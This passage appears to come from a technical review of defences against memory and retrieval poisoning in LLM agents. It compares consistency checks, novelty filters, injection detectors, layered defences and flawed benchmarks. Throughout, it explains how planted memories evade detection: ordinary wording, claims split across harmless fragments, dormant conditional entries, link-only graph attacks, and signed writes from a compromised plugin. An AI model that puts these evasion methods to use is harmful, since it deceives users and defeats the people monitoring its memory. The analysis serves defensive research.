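$$r(x,m)=\min\big(1,\;0.45\,a+0.35\,s+0.20\,u\big)$$

Here *a* measures how many words the two share, *s* whether details such as email addresses differ, and *u* whether *x* contains words of change such as "replace". The check rejects *x* if the highest score over all trusted entries exceeds 0.58. The novelty filter computes

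$$r(x)=0.55\,n+0.25\,q+0.20\,e$$

where *n* is the share of words that do not occur in trusted memory, *q* measures how new the entry's addresses and similar details are, and *e* marks suspicious external references. It rejects the entry above 0.68.

Suppose the store holds the correct email address for invoices, and a planted entry gives a different one. With invented values of *a* = 0.8, *s* = 1 and *u* = 1, the consistency score is 0.91, and the check rejects the entry. If only a fifth of the entry's words are new and the address counts as fully new, the novelty score is 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.36, and the filter stores the entry. A false entry on a familiar subject mostly uses familiar words, so novelty is a poor guide to whether it is false.

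The tests also favoured the consistency check. Every case begins with a true history, which the check treats as trusted, so there is always something true that a single false entry can contradict.

The high clean accuracy also doesn't show how the check treats legitimate updates. A true notice that the invoice address had changed would get the same score of 0.91, and the check would reject it. The clean runs could not reveal such errors because they contained only the initial history, which both filters admit without checking. Gao and colleagues built a separate test with legitimate updates, but report results only for the control that refuses every write. They set adjustable thresholds to keep 85 percent of the clean entries in a calibration set, which implies a false positive rate of about 15 percent on similar entries.

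### Harm that no single entry contains

Let *h*(*S*, *q*) be 1 if the entries in *S* mislead the model when it receives task *q*, and 0 otherwise. For a split claim with two pieces, A and B,

$$h(\{A\},q)=h(\{B\},q)=0,\qquad h(\{A,B\},q)=1$$

Nothing in A alone justifies rejecting it, since an honest user could have written the same sentence. Rejecting every sentence that might later form part of a falsehood would leave little in the store. When B arrives, a check could in principle examine it together with everything already stored. But the consistency check compares it with one trusted entry at a time, and neither A nor B has to contradict any of those entries.

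For a dormant entry *x*, the missing information is the later task *q′*:

$$h(\{x\},q)=0\ \text{for everyday tasks},\qquad h(\{x\},q')=1$$

Legitimate memories also contain conditional rules, such as "copy Ana on the Friday report". Whether such a rule is harmful may depend on who the recipient is, which the entry may not show. Some dormant entries do look unsafe from the start, which may be why the language-model judge did better on them than the consistency check.

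Gao and colleagues also found that in 39 percent of split-claim cases under write-time defences, the store accepted all the pieces but the search did not return them together. When it did, they pushed the answer towards the attacker's target 84 percent of the time. The system retrieved only three entries per task, and split claims succeeded far more often when it retrieved more. An operator who retrieves more entries to improve answers may therefore also help attackers.

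The search method also affected attack success. With 500 background memories in Mem0 and no defence, attacks succeeded about 21 percent of the time when the search used embeddings alone and 39 to 43 percent of the time when it also used keywords. Thornton had found the opposite for attacks on document stores, so neither search method is safer in general.

A memory store can also mislead a model without containing anything false. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) examines stores that link entries in a network and use the links to choose what the model reads. An attacker who adds only links can change which true entries the model receives. For example, the model might read that a supplier failed an audit but not that the supplier passed the next one. A check on each selected entry finds only authentic text. Lin and colleagues describe a slower version, in which a cluster of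 slightly biased memories could shift an agent's behaviour long before any one of them triggers a classifier.

### What a detector depends on

Every detector compares an entry with a reference, such as a writer's past behaviour, other entries, or a source passage. If the reference is wrong, the detector may accept false entries and flag true ones.

| Check | Reference | Entries it tends to miss |
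|---|---|---|
| Write log and source labels | Usual behaviour of trusted writers | False text from a trusted writer, or from one who writes slowly |
| Outlier tests on embeddings | Good entries or past questions | False entries that resemble good ones, or that target new questions |
| Group checks | Usual similarity between entries | Single planted texts, and groups with varied wording |
| Perplexity and GMTP | Ordinary language | Fluent false statements, including most hallucinations |
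| Activation and attention detectors | Labelled examples of attacks | Attacks unlike those examples |
| Removal tests | The answer without the entry | Repeated claims, if the test removes one copy at a time |
| Contradiction check | Entries already in the store | The first entry on a subject, split claims, and false "updates" |
| Comparison of retrieved entries | The majority of them | False entries in the majority, or with no competitor |
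| Groundedness check | The source passage | Faithful copies of a false source |

Even with a sound reference, planted and good entries must get different scores. Let *P*(*v*) and *Q*(*v*) be the shares of planted and good entries with score *v*. Whatever set of scores the check flags, its detection rate *D* and false positive rate *F* satisfy

$$D-F\;\le\;\frac12\sum_v\lvert P(v)-Q(v)\rvert$$

Suppose 70 percent of good entries score low, 20 percent medium and 10 percent high, while the shares for planted entries are 50, 25 and 25 percent. The detection rate can then exceed the false positive rate by at most ½(20 + 5 + 15) = 20 percentage points. A check on this score with a 2 percent false positive rate can therefore detect at most 22 percent of planted entries, whatever the threshold. The sentence "Supplier payments go to the account ending in 4417" has the same wording whether it is true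 or planted, so a score based on wording alone can't separate the two.

Dash and colleagues measured how much detectors of malicious instructions depend on suspicious wording. They compared attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, with attacks that read like ordinary facts or records of past work.

| Detector | Detection rate, recognisable signs | Detection rate, ordinary wording | False positive rate |
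|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | Under 1% |
| PIGuard, retrained on memory attacks | 48% | 47% | 5% |

PromptArmor uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as its guard, but it still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking entries. Adapting it to memory attacks did not improve its results. Retraining PIGuard helped it detect entries with ordinary wording, but it still missed about half of both kinds. The test delivered some attacks as labelled text instead of through real tool calls, so the rates could differ in practice.

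Monitoring what an agent does with its memory has a similar problem. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector that reads the log of an agent's tool calls and looks for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. If the software inserts memories automatically, the log contains no lookup. If the agent looks them up itself, legitimate work produces the same pattern as an attack, and the detector flagged 25 to 58 percent of harmless sessions. If one session in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85 percent of its alerts would be correct. When the rule also checked the recipient, it still flagged 45 percent of legitimate business emails to outside addresses.

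A detection rate applies only to the attacks in the test. CleanBase missed 96 percent of the texts planted by the best-informed attacker in its tests, and rewording got some entries past MEMSAD. The detector that Kumar and Sahaym trained let through 98 percent of the documents planted by an attacker who could learn only whether each one had passed.

### How much a second layer adds

Since each check misses different entries, combining several seems an obvious remedy. How much this helps depends on how often they miss the same ones. If two checks have miss rates *m₁* and *m₂*, and φ is the correlation between their misses, both miss an entry with probability

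$$m_1m_2+\varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two checks each miss 20 percent of bad entries, together they miss 4 percent when their misses are independent, 12 percent when the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.5, and 20 percent when φ is 1. Combining checks also raises the false alarm rate. Three independent checks that each flag 2 percent of good entries would together flag about 5.9 percent.

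The combined defence of Gao and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much its layers overlap. Suppose each layer lets the same fraction of attacks succeed whether or not the others are present. For split claims, the expected success rate is then

$$51.7\%\times\frac{22.5}{51.7}\times\frac{20.4}{51.7}\times\frac{17.0}{51.7}\approx 2.9\%$$

where 17.0 percent is the result for source weights alone. The same calculation for the other classes gives the third column below.

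| Class | Best single layer | Expected if independent | Measured with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single false entry | 4.8% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Split claim | 17.0% | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| Dormant entry | 27.8% | 18.3% | 14.2% |

For split claims, the measured rate is four times what it would be if the three layers were independent. These attacks can fail if one piece is missing, so the layers may largely stop the same fragile cases and miss the same robust ones. For dormant entries, the layers did better than independence predicts, which suggests they caught different entries. For single false entries, the consistency check accounted for nearly all the detections.

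Checks based on different evidence can fail against the same attack. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested defences that look for unusual entries and defences that cryptographically sign each write. Both failed when an attacker had taken over a component with permission to write, such as a plugin. The component's false entries carried valid signatures and could look ordinary.

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, assign each check to the place where an attack enters, whether the stored history, the retrieved content or the instructions. They argue that a check covers only its own place. Their check for altered history detected all 126 changes with every model tested, with no false alarms, and their full set of defences reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 70 percent to zero. Yet none of the defences flagged false claims spread over individually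 harmless fragments. Their filter stopped every planted instruction in a recognisable form, but models followed 48 to 50 percent of those worded differently, about as many as without the filter. These results come from a preprint by independent researchers.

### Tests that reuse known attacks

Near-perfect results are common in this field. For example, Jiao and colleagues report that GuardRAG removed every text planted by the black-box PoisonedRAG attack on two question sets. This is good evidence that GuardRAG works against that attack, but other attacks may lack some of its features.

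Kumar and Sahaym found that PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. A detector could therefore score high just by looking for a copy of the question. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, eight used planted texts with this copy, and five used texts that stood out by their length or repetition. They could not determine how the planted texts were constructed in six others.

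To see how much the copied question matters, researchers deleted it from PoisonedRAG's texts for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93 percent of the shortened texts for their target questions. The false positive rates below are for these shortened texts.

| Check | Miss rate with the copied question | Miss rate without it | False positive rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
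| Looking for the question in the text | 0% | 88% | 2% |
| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6% |
| Search for near-duplicates | 68% | 99% | 1% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | Under 1% |
| Contradiction check | 94% | 87% | 39% |

The defence in the first row, though not a serious one, beat most of the published ones until the copied question was removed. RAGuard, a filter that combines perplexity with similarity to the question, then lost most of its effectiveness. The two methods that look for groups lost much less in this store. In a medical store, however, TrustRAG's clustering stage caught all the planted texts until they were as long as the clean ones, when it missed 83 percent. The contradiction check removed a larger share of the good documents than of the planted ones, probably because the planted texts agreed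 with one another and formed the largest consistent set.

The study used only 40 test questions per store and one encoder, and it tested the researchers' own versions of several defences. When they ran the original code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender, deleting the question had a smaller effect. With ten retrieved texts, TrustRAG's clustering removed 98 percent of the planted texts, compared with 99.6 percent before the question was deleted.

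Differences in length also complicate the results for D-SCAN, the attention detector. The planted texts in its test had 119 to 162 words, while the clean ones all had 100. Kumar and Sahaym calculate that word count alone would separate them with an AUC of 0.999, higher than D-SCAN's score. D-SCAN divides each document's attention by its length, so it may not rely on this difference, but the test can't rule out that it does.

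Tests labelled "adaptive" can be narrow. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which introduced a defence called RAGuard, tested it against two adaptive attacks. In one, GPT-4 paraphrased the planted texts, and in the other, people rewrote them. As described, neither attack searched for wording that lowers the filter's score. *RAGuard* (2026), which covers a different defence with the same name, limits its claims to the kind of poisoning it tested and names established attacks such as PoisonedRAG as the most important next test.

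The choice of comparison can also inflate a score. Leong's detector reached an AUC of 0.99 at separating successful attacks from failed ones, but the test included no harmless sessions. An earlier version of the paper recommended the detector as a first filter. Leong withdrew that recommendation after measuring how many harmless sessions the detector flagged.
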